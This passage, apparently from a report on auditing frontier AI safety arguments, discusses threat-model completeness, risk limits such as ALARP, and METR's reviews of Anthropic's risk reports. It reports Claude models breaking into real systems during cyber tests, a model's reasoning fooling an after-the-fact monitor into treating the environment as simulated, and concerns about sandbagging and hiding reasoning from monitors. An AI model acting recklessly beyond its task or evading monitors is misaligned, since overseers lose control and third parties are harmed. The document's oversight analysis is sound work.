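Incident records give some idea of how often new kinds of incident still occur. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good showed that the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past events that are the only one of their kind. If 5 of 20 incidents are one of a kind, the chance is about 25%. This estimate assumes that the next incident will arise in the same conditions as the earlier ones, so it doesn't account for dangers that appear only when models become more capable.

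A developer can also invite anyone to challenge its list. Anthropic already pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it could also pay those who find pathways missing from its list. thezvi reports that a METR staff member who probed Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. If one person could find several, a larger group would probably find more.

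After these searches, a developer can defend the modest claim that nobody had found another serious pathway by a given date. It can also keep part of its risk limit in reserve for unlisted dangers. The aviation limit of one in a billion allows for 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so an aircraft with 60 on its list has room for some that nobody noticed. If an AI developer's limit were one in 10 million a year and each of eight pathways used one in 100 million, a fifth of the limit would remain. Nobody can show that a fifth is enough, so a serious incident from an unlisted danger should reopen that question.

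### What Anthropic had foreseen before the 2026 incidents

The four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests are a check on how well Anthropic had foreseen the dangers. The documents it publishes with new models had already described milder cases of the two faults it later identified in the incidents, recklessness and biased reasoning about evidence. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It thinks its testing probably still has other gaps like this. The incidents also changed its view of how severe the consequences of these faults could be.

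Anthropic concludes that the incidents do not represent a new kind of misalignment. That is reasonable, but it shows how much a claim of completeness depends on how the list is worded. An entry such as "the model acts recklessly" would have covered all four incidents but been too vague to guide testing. Testers would have known exactly what to check if the entry had been "the test is online by mistake and has no permitted solution", but a list that specific would need thousands of entries.

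None of the eight pathways fits the incidents well. The pathways mostly involve sabotage or escape, whereas these models were trying to finish the exercises Anthropic had set them. thezvi criticises the threat model for concentrating on intentional harm, and points to failures at OpenAI, leading up to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, that mostly did incidental harm. Anthropic's own incidents led it to raise its overall risk rating, even though the list didn't cover them well. This weakens a reply Anthropic could make, that its list is about catastrophes and none of these incidents was one.

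Isolating the tests as intended would have prevented the four incidents, but it wouldn't have dealt with every case. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access in its separate test of Mythos 5, as was then standard in its cyber testing. The institute has since stopped this practice.

Anthropic also checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. The same mistaken belief could therefore both remove a model's restraint and prevent a monitor from catching what the model did. A threat model needs to include such combined failures as well as single ones.

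Anthropic searched its test runs only after another developer had disclosed an incident, which is a good argument for sharing incident records. It is less clear whether anyone had foreseen the danger. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it. Anthropic needs a better way to handle warnings if someone had, and a better way to search for dangers if no one had.

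### Weinberg's trans-scientific questions

In a 1972 essay, Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be asked of science but that science can't answer. One example was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate. To detect an increase of half a percent with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 8 billion mice.

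The question about radiation has a true answer that is impractical to find. The same is true of whether a threat model omits a serious danger, though a later incident may reveal the answer. Weinberg also counted questions about what is valuable as trans-scientific, and more experiments on mice would not answer them. Whether people should bear a risk is one of these questions, even when everyone agrees on how large the risk is.

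Weinberg thought that scientists should make clear where science ends, and that the public should help decide the questions beyond that point. A safety argument can follow this advice by stating the estimated risk separately from the reasons for accepting it. The phrase "acceptably low" combines the two, so a reader who disagrees can't tell whether the dispute is about facts or values.

### As low as reasonably practicable

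Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts' interpretation comes from a 1949 case about a miner's death. A company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

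The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts this rule inside a wider framework, based on one person's yearly risk of death:

| Yearly risk to one person | How the HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

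In an invented example, a chemical plant exposes each of 200 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year. Over 25 years, the expected number of deaths is 200 × 25 ÷ 100,000, or 0.05. If society values preventing one death at £2 million, removing the whole risk is worth £100,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a £250,000 barrier that did this. But if the company can refuse only when the cost is "grossly disproportionate", meaning more than three times the benefit, it has to build the barrier.

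In the earlier calculation, safeguards on an AI model were worth having when the probability *p* of danger exceeded *c*/*L*, their cost divided by the loss they would prevent. With a disproportion factor *g*, a developer would need them when

*p* > *c*/(*g* × *L*).

A factor of 10 would therefore require safeguards at a tenth of the probability. The HSE sets no single factor but expects a larger one for larger risks.

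Several parties share the decision. Parliament created the duty. The HSE developed its limits after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant and revised them after public comment. The company makes the first judgment about which precautions are reasonable, and inspectors can order it to do more or stop work. If the case goes to court, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

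The rule would be harder to apply to advanced AI. Companies usually satisfy inspectors by following established good practice, and little such practice exists for preventing AI catastrophes. The limits can also conflict. In the 2025 survey of biological risk described earlier, the median expert thought that sufficiently capable AI would raise the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, each person's yearly risk would rise by about 1 in 7 million, which the HSE would call broadly acceptable. But the HSE also limits the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people to 1 in 5,000 a year for one industrial site, and 1.2% is 60 times that. The HSE didn't design this limit for a whole industry or for epidemics. Experts can do both calculations, but they can't tell from their expertise which limit should apply.

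### When developers set their own limits

An AI developer has much more freedom than a British chemical company. In its August report, Anthropic announced changes to two of its own thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. According to thezvi, the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, not on other ways it might help.

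The overall rating is also loosely defined. thezvi knows of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and leans toward "medium" where Anthropic chose "low". The report also discusses the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company would not release its strongest model but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic thus estimated the risk, described the benefits, chose the limit and decided it could continue.

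Experts mostly don't want companies to have this much control. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also saw conflicts of interest as a problem, because a company might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

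The participants did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. The options included cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, limits from other industries and people's preferences. One would expect this disagreement if the choice depends on values. The survey is limited evidence because it took place in autumn 2024 and its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Schuett and colleagues also held a public consultation, which isn't the same as surveying a representative sample of the people who would bear the risk.

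There are practical reasons to let developers decide for now. They know their models best, and few outsiders can study a model that a company keeps for internal use. Developers can also decide quickly, whereas the survey's findings appeared ten months after it closed. Somebody has to decide, and even under the EU Code, developers judge whether a risk is acceptable. The United States has no agency that limits catastrophic risk from AI as the HSE limits risk from industrial plants. thezvi, who often criticizes Anthropic and OpenAI, thinks both have so far made what seem like good decisions about releases.

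These reasons only partly justify letting developers decide what risk is acceptable. Knowing a model well qualifies a developer to estimate the risk, but not to accept it on behalf of strangers. Speed matters when applying a limit to a new model, but a public body could set the limit years earlier, as aviation regulators did. Companies make the decision today because there is no regulator, but they still have a conflict of interest. A developer earns money from a release, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never used the product.

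Until a public body sets a risk limit, a developer could publish its own numerical limit before training a model, explain where the number came from, and accept the burden of showing that the model meets it. This would prevent the developer from changing what "low" means after seeing the results, though it would not make the estimates more reliable.

### Testing the people who approve the risk

Anyone who accepts a risk should at least understand the argument that describes it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this understanding is becoming harder to take for granted. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Now they may be working under great time pressure, and AI can write a coherent document that nobody in the company really understands.

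Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. A shared document first explains why the argument is good enough to rely on. It covers whether the argument is consistent, is supported by facts, uses simplifications that are close enough to the truth, and agrees with outside knowledge.

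Each decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. They also list what they don't understand and whether it matters, and note anything that makes them uneasy, since unease may point to a defeater. The evidence comes from five abilities, which an assessor could test in the running example with questions like these:

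| Ability | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why is a score of 6 out of 40 evidence that the model is safe? |
| Reason | If attackers can spend ten times as much as the testers did, which claim is in doubt? |
| Predict | What happens to the remaining risk if the test misses 50% of capable models instead of 5%? |
| Challenge | What is the strongest reason to think that the threat model is incomplete? |
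| Revise | What discovery after release would make you withdraw the model? |

A manager who predicts little change, instead of the roughly ninefold increase calculated earlier, has misunderstood how much the decision depends on the test.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The exercise changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. For example, the team questioned whether taking the agent offline would help if its code was already in robots the company had shipped. The team also found that such a company would benefit from the AI developer's own safety case for the model, which developers don't currently make available.

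Nobody has yet taken the team's tests of understanding, so there is no evidence that the tests distinguish managers who understand from those who have memorised good answers. To make memorising harder, someone outside the manager's team could write new questions for each decision.

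## How judgments in AI safety arguments are audited

An outsider needs to see the evidence a developer used in order to check the developer's judgment. Aviation regulators can demand such evidence from a manufacturer. Outside evaluators of AI mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, and the developer also has a say in what they publish. The best-documented audits are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

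### The steps of a review

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published the company's first report of this kind along with two reviews, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR. METR's review took about ten weeks and went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report and showed which passages it planned to cut from the public version. It also shared its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.
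2. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, and asked the company whether it could confirm each one.
3. METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers.
4. METR requested more detail on five subjects, such as the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and whether any employee had reported a problem.
5. METR picked out the report's major claims and rated each one.
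6. Anthropic revised the report, and METR revised its review.
7. Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information before publication.

One assumption on the checklist was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test during training. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything a researcher would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's capabilities. METR published the questions without the answers, which it couldn't make public.

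Anthropic first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked follow-up questions, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Because a company can be wrong about its own training, an auditor has to ask for the evidence behind its answers.

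The interviews were a much weaker check. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Even if METR had picked that person at random, the result would have been consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 95% of the other knowledgeable staff contradicting Anthropic. METR also couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power it had used for this model than for earlier ones.

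### Rating the claims

METR rated 16 claims on whether the reasoning supported them (analytical rigour), whether Anthropic had given enough information (adequacy of information), and whether METR agreed with them.

| Rating | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: no issues, or only minor ones | 13 claims | 12 claims |
| Non-critical: at least one significant issue | 3 claims | 3 claims |
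| Critical: an issue that overturns the main conclusion | None | None |
| Not applicable | None | 1 claim |

METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. Rating agreement with a claim separately from the argument for it, instead of giving one overall grade, lets a reviewer accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument. METR did this in May 2026 with Anthropic's survey of its staff.

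METR also complained that the report didn't make clear how much each piece of evidence mattered. It asked Anthropic to identify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Auditors with limited time especially need this information, because it shows them which evidence to check first.

One of the 16 claims was that low risk on all nine listed pathways meant low sabotage risk overall. METR agreed with the claim and rated it sufficient on both counts. A year later, METR advised Anthropic to add a pathway in which AI undermines the company's own safety decisions, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Reviewers find it as hard as developers do to judge whether a list is complete.

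### How corrections reach the public

An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of these before publication, so the published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, a few of them new. The fixes improved the risk report, but readers can't see everything the company had originally thought good enough.

In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed (METR, 2026). In May, it published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research and recommended that readers use the original. The updated review covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR promised a further update if Anthropic's final text differed in a way that affected METR's opinion.

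METR was right to recommend the original report over a corrected one, which would show what Anthropic believes now. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, so the argument that mattered for that decision was the one it had at the time, including a missing survey answer that it had counted as a no.

### Who controls the text

Reviewers' access to information varied from one review to the next. For the March review, METR (2026) could read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, and the company answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR also received an internal review, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey questions, whose wording it criticised. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the risk report.

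Anthropic's power over what METR published varied too:

| METR's review | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage | Check the text under a non-disclosure agreement | Asked for no changes |
| 20 October 2026, on misalignment | Veto the review or cut any part of it | Cut nothing; METR made minor edits after its feedback |
| 5 November 2026, on the pace of research | Cut any non-public information | Cut most of the evidence METR found most informative |

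In 2025 METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks and wouldn't try to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts Anthropic was making to its own report. METR considered how much was cut and why, how the company's interests were balanced against the public's, and whether any cut affected a point on which the two disagreed. It thought the cuts were reasonable, and persuaded Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information.

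If a company can veto the publication of reviews, readers can't tell from the published ones whether it blocked any others, even if it never used the veto. METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 has the same problem, because it let companies leave silently. METR did state that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

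Evaluators also restrict information among themselves. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This secrecy makes companies more willing to share information, but fewer colleagues can then check the researchers' work.

### Working inside the company

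Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to that of employees. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

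春夏冬 reports that six METR staff received company computers, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The six may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

Anthropic grades arrangements with outside evaluators in three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators see only what a narrow study needs and must get the company's approval to publish. In the upper two, they can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require them to remove information in agreed categories. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of those categories, though evaluators may say whether they think a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

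The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it excludes architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and the information usually has little relevance to risk. When it is relevant, staff can share it with explicit approval.

That last exclusion may matter more than Anthropic suggests. METR's 2025 checklist included the assumption that the model doesn't do especially large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. If it did, it could plan to sandbag without writing anything down. To check this, an evaluator would need to know something about the architecture and would have to ask the company for permission.

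### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's on-site work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

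METR could publish its main conclusions freely, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

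METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This sounds broader than the agreed categories in the October announcement, and the public can't tell whether the categories are very wide or the assessment had different terms.

The redactions left the public more dependent on METR's judgment than METR wanted. METR had to use a lot of judgment because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The readers who most want to see that evidence might therefore disagree with METR about what it means. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. The range from the benchmark analysis described earlier was about as wide. The two ranges measure different things, but they suggest that eleven weeks of access did little to reduce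 uncertainty about the pace.

METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare it with the public one. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it made the judgment look more certain than it was, and outsiders had no way to discover this.

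### Parliament's request

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's assessment. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that the company had a week to supply it or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. In a letter for the company, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) gave one general reason for all the redactions: the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

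Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic's stated reason supports him, since a committee doesn't build AI models. The remaining risk is a leak, and Anthropic already accepts some risk of that with METR, which works with its competitors. A committee would still need technical advisers to understand the evidence.

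Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if the alternative was no assessment at all, but suggested that the US Congress should subpoena the company to see the redacted material.

### What the rules require

No rule required Anthropic to let METR review its safety argument. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this. Developers who sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find suitable evaluators after an early search. They must give the evaluators' available reports to the EU's AI Office, or explain why no outside evaluator took part. But the Code doesn't require evaluators to check whether the developer's whole safety argument is sound, which METR does in its reviews.

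California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Their report on each new model must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an audit. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as they can, and keep the full text for five years.

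When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it committed to outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers must know AI safety research well, have no major conflicts of interest, and see all or nearly all of the report. Their review must be public. Anthropic said at the time that its models didn't yet require this, so METR's early reviews were voluntary trials. The policy calls for a review of the argument itself, which goes further than the Code or SB 53, but it is also the easiest of the three to change because Anthropic wrote it. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

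### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, thinks verification is the wrong goal for now. In her view, companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, so outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing much more concrete evidence. Other scientists would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' decisions on hard scientific questions. Cotra writes that "they should be able to read our reports and form their own views".

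She expects three benefits. AI companies would learn from one another's safety methods, which they rarely share privately because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress, could join the debate. The public could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Developers mainly reply that they need to keep some details confidential, and part of this argument is convincing. Publishing details of a training method could help a competitor move faster, and if faster progress is dangerous, this could increase the risk that the audit is supposed to measure. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around redactions. She says METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

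The objection that publishing evidence helps competitors applies to some evidence much more than to the rest. A competitor learns little about training from an auditor's miss rate, the wording of a survey or the number of staff who disagreed. Training details are more sensitive, but they lose value as methods change. A developer could therefore set an expiry date for each redaction, then either publish the passage or justify redacting it again. In the meantime, a second evaluator could read the full evidence and publish its own conclusion. If the two evaluators disagreed, the public would at least know that the conclusion depended on who judged the evidence.

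### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. As evidence that METR lacks independence, SE Gyges cites its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw.

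METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which SE Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. METR says it is funded by donations, reduces conflicts of interest where it can, and discloses the rest in its assessments.

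METR appears independent in its published work, where it sharply criticised the evidence in both the February and the August risk reports. It also agreed, in October 2025 and again in May, October and November 2026, that catastrophic risk was low. It may well have been right each time, but a lenient reviewer would have reached the same conclusions, so agreement alone can't show how well METR spots an unsafe model. Somebody could test this by giving several evaluators a realistic risk report with planted errors and publishing how many each found.

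The criticism that auditors have too few staff is stronger. METR had about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic had thousands. Two and a half people can investigate one question well in eleven weeks, but they can't monitor a whole company. Even the FAA's 45 staff were too few to oversee Boeing's delegated organisation.

Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has. Bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't send them away for being difficult. METR can publish or refuse to continue, which would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't stop a release. Anthropic says it admits evaluators voluntarily and thinks every frontier developer should do the same. If the law required developers to admit evaluators, evaluators would depend less on developers' goodwill.

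Another problem is how to pay for more evaluators. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. The biosecurity group SecureBio got 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions for its review of the chemical and biological section of the February risk report, but Anthropic could veto that review too.

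### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who speak openly only if they think it is safe. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

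OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

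The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs to be able to punish real leaks, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a valid concern. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who can't tell which conversation with an evaluator broke the rule may avoid such conversations. The next evaluator would then hear fewer objections and might take this as a sign that staff agree.

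The law offers limited help to staff who report dangers. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. The EU Code treats not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

A developer could prevent much of the uncertainty about what employees may tell an evaluator by agreeing on rules with the evaluator in writing before the audit begins. The rules would state which employees may speak to the evaluator, about what, and through which channels, and the developer would promise not to punish anyone who follows them. In 2025 Anthropic let METR contact employees privately, which is a good start. Someone outside the management chain should decide disputes about whether an employee broke the rules. Staff also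 need a way to put objections on file, so that the evaluator can find them without having to meet the people who raised them. Staff at the US nuclear regulator can do this through its non-concurrence process.

### An audit record for the running example

A short record of each decisive judgment, written before the release, is the most useful thing a developer can give an auditor. The record below covers the claim about capability elicitation in the running example, where the model is released on 1 February 2027. All the details are invented, including the price of €2 per million tokens.

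| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For six months, no non-expert with ordinary paid access and €10,000 of usage will get the model to the threshold of 14 puzzles out of 40. |
| Judge | The head of capability testing. Her last 20 estimates of model scores earned a calibration score of 0.62. |
| Interests | She owns shares in the company, which has already announced the release date. |
| Evidence seen | The model solved 5 puzzles with 5 million tokens each and 6 with 10 million. Four earlier models later gained up to 5 puzzles within six months. She saw no runs above 10 million tokens. |
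| Reasons | Spread over 40 puzzles, €10,000 buys 125 million tokens for each. If every doubling adds one puzzle, the model would solve 9 or 10. |
| Confidence | 90% |
| Dissent | One of the five testers refused to sign because the score was still rising. The judge replied that few attackers would spend so much. |
| What would change the judgment | Someone gets the model to solve 10 puzzles, or the price of tokens halves. |
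| Expiry date | 1 August 2027 |
| Reviewer's finding | Analytical rigour: critical issue. Adequacy of information: significant issue. Agreement: disagrees with the claim. |

The reviewer found the critical issue in the judge's reasons, where the judge had divided the budget among 40 puzzles, although an attacker who wants to break into one system can spend all €10,000 on it. On the same trend, about €5,100 per puzzle is enough to bring the model to the threshold, as calculated earlier. If the record had contained only the claim and the 90%, the reviewer would have had nothing to check. The dissenting tester had pointed to this problem, and the judge's reply didn't answer it, because the claim already assumed an attacker with €10,000.

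Her confidence was also hard to justify. By the rule used earlier for margins, four past gains support only about 80% confidence that the next gain will be no larger than 5 puzzles. Her good calibration score came from predicting the next test result, which is easier than predicting what strangers will manage in six months.

The developer could respond by limiting each customer to €1,000 of usage over the six months and running the 34 unsolved puzzles at that budget, which would cost at most €34,000. The model's total would have to be 8 or less to leave room for a later gain of 5 puzzles. On the present trend it would be 11 or 12, so the developer should expect the claim to fail and prepare safeguards that work even if the model has the ability. The reviewer would then publish an updated finding and leave the original in place.
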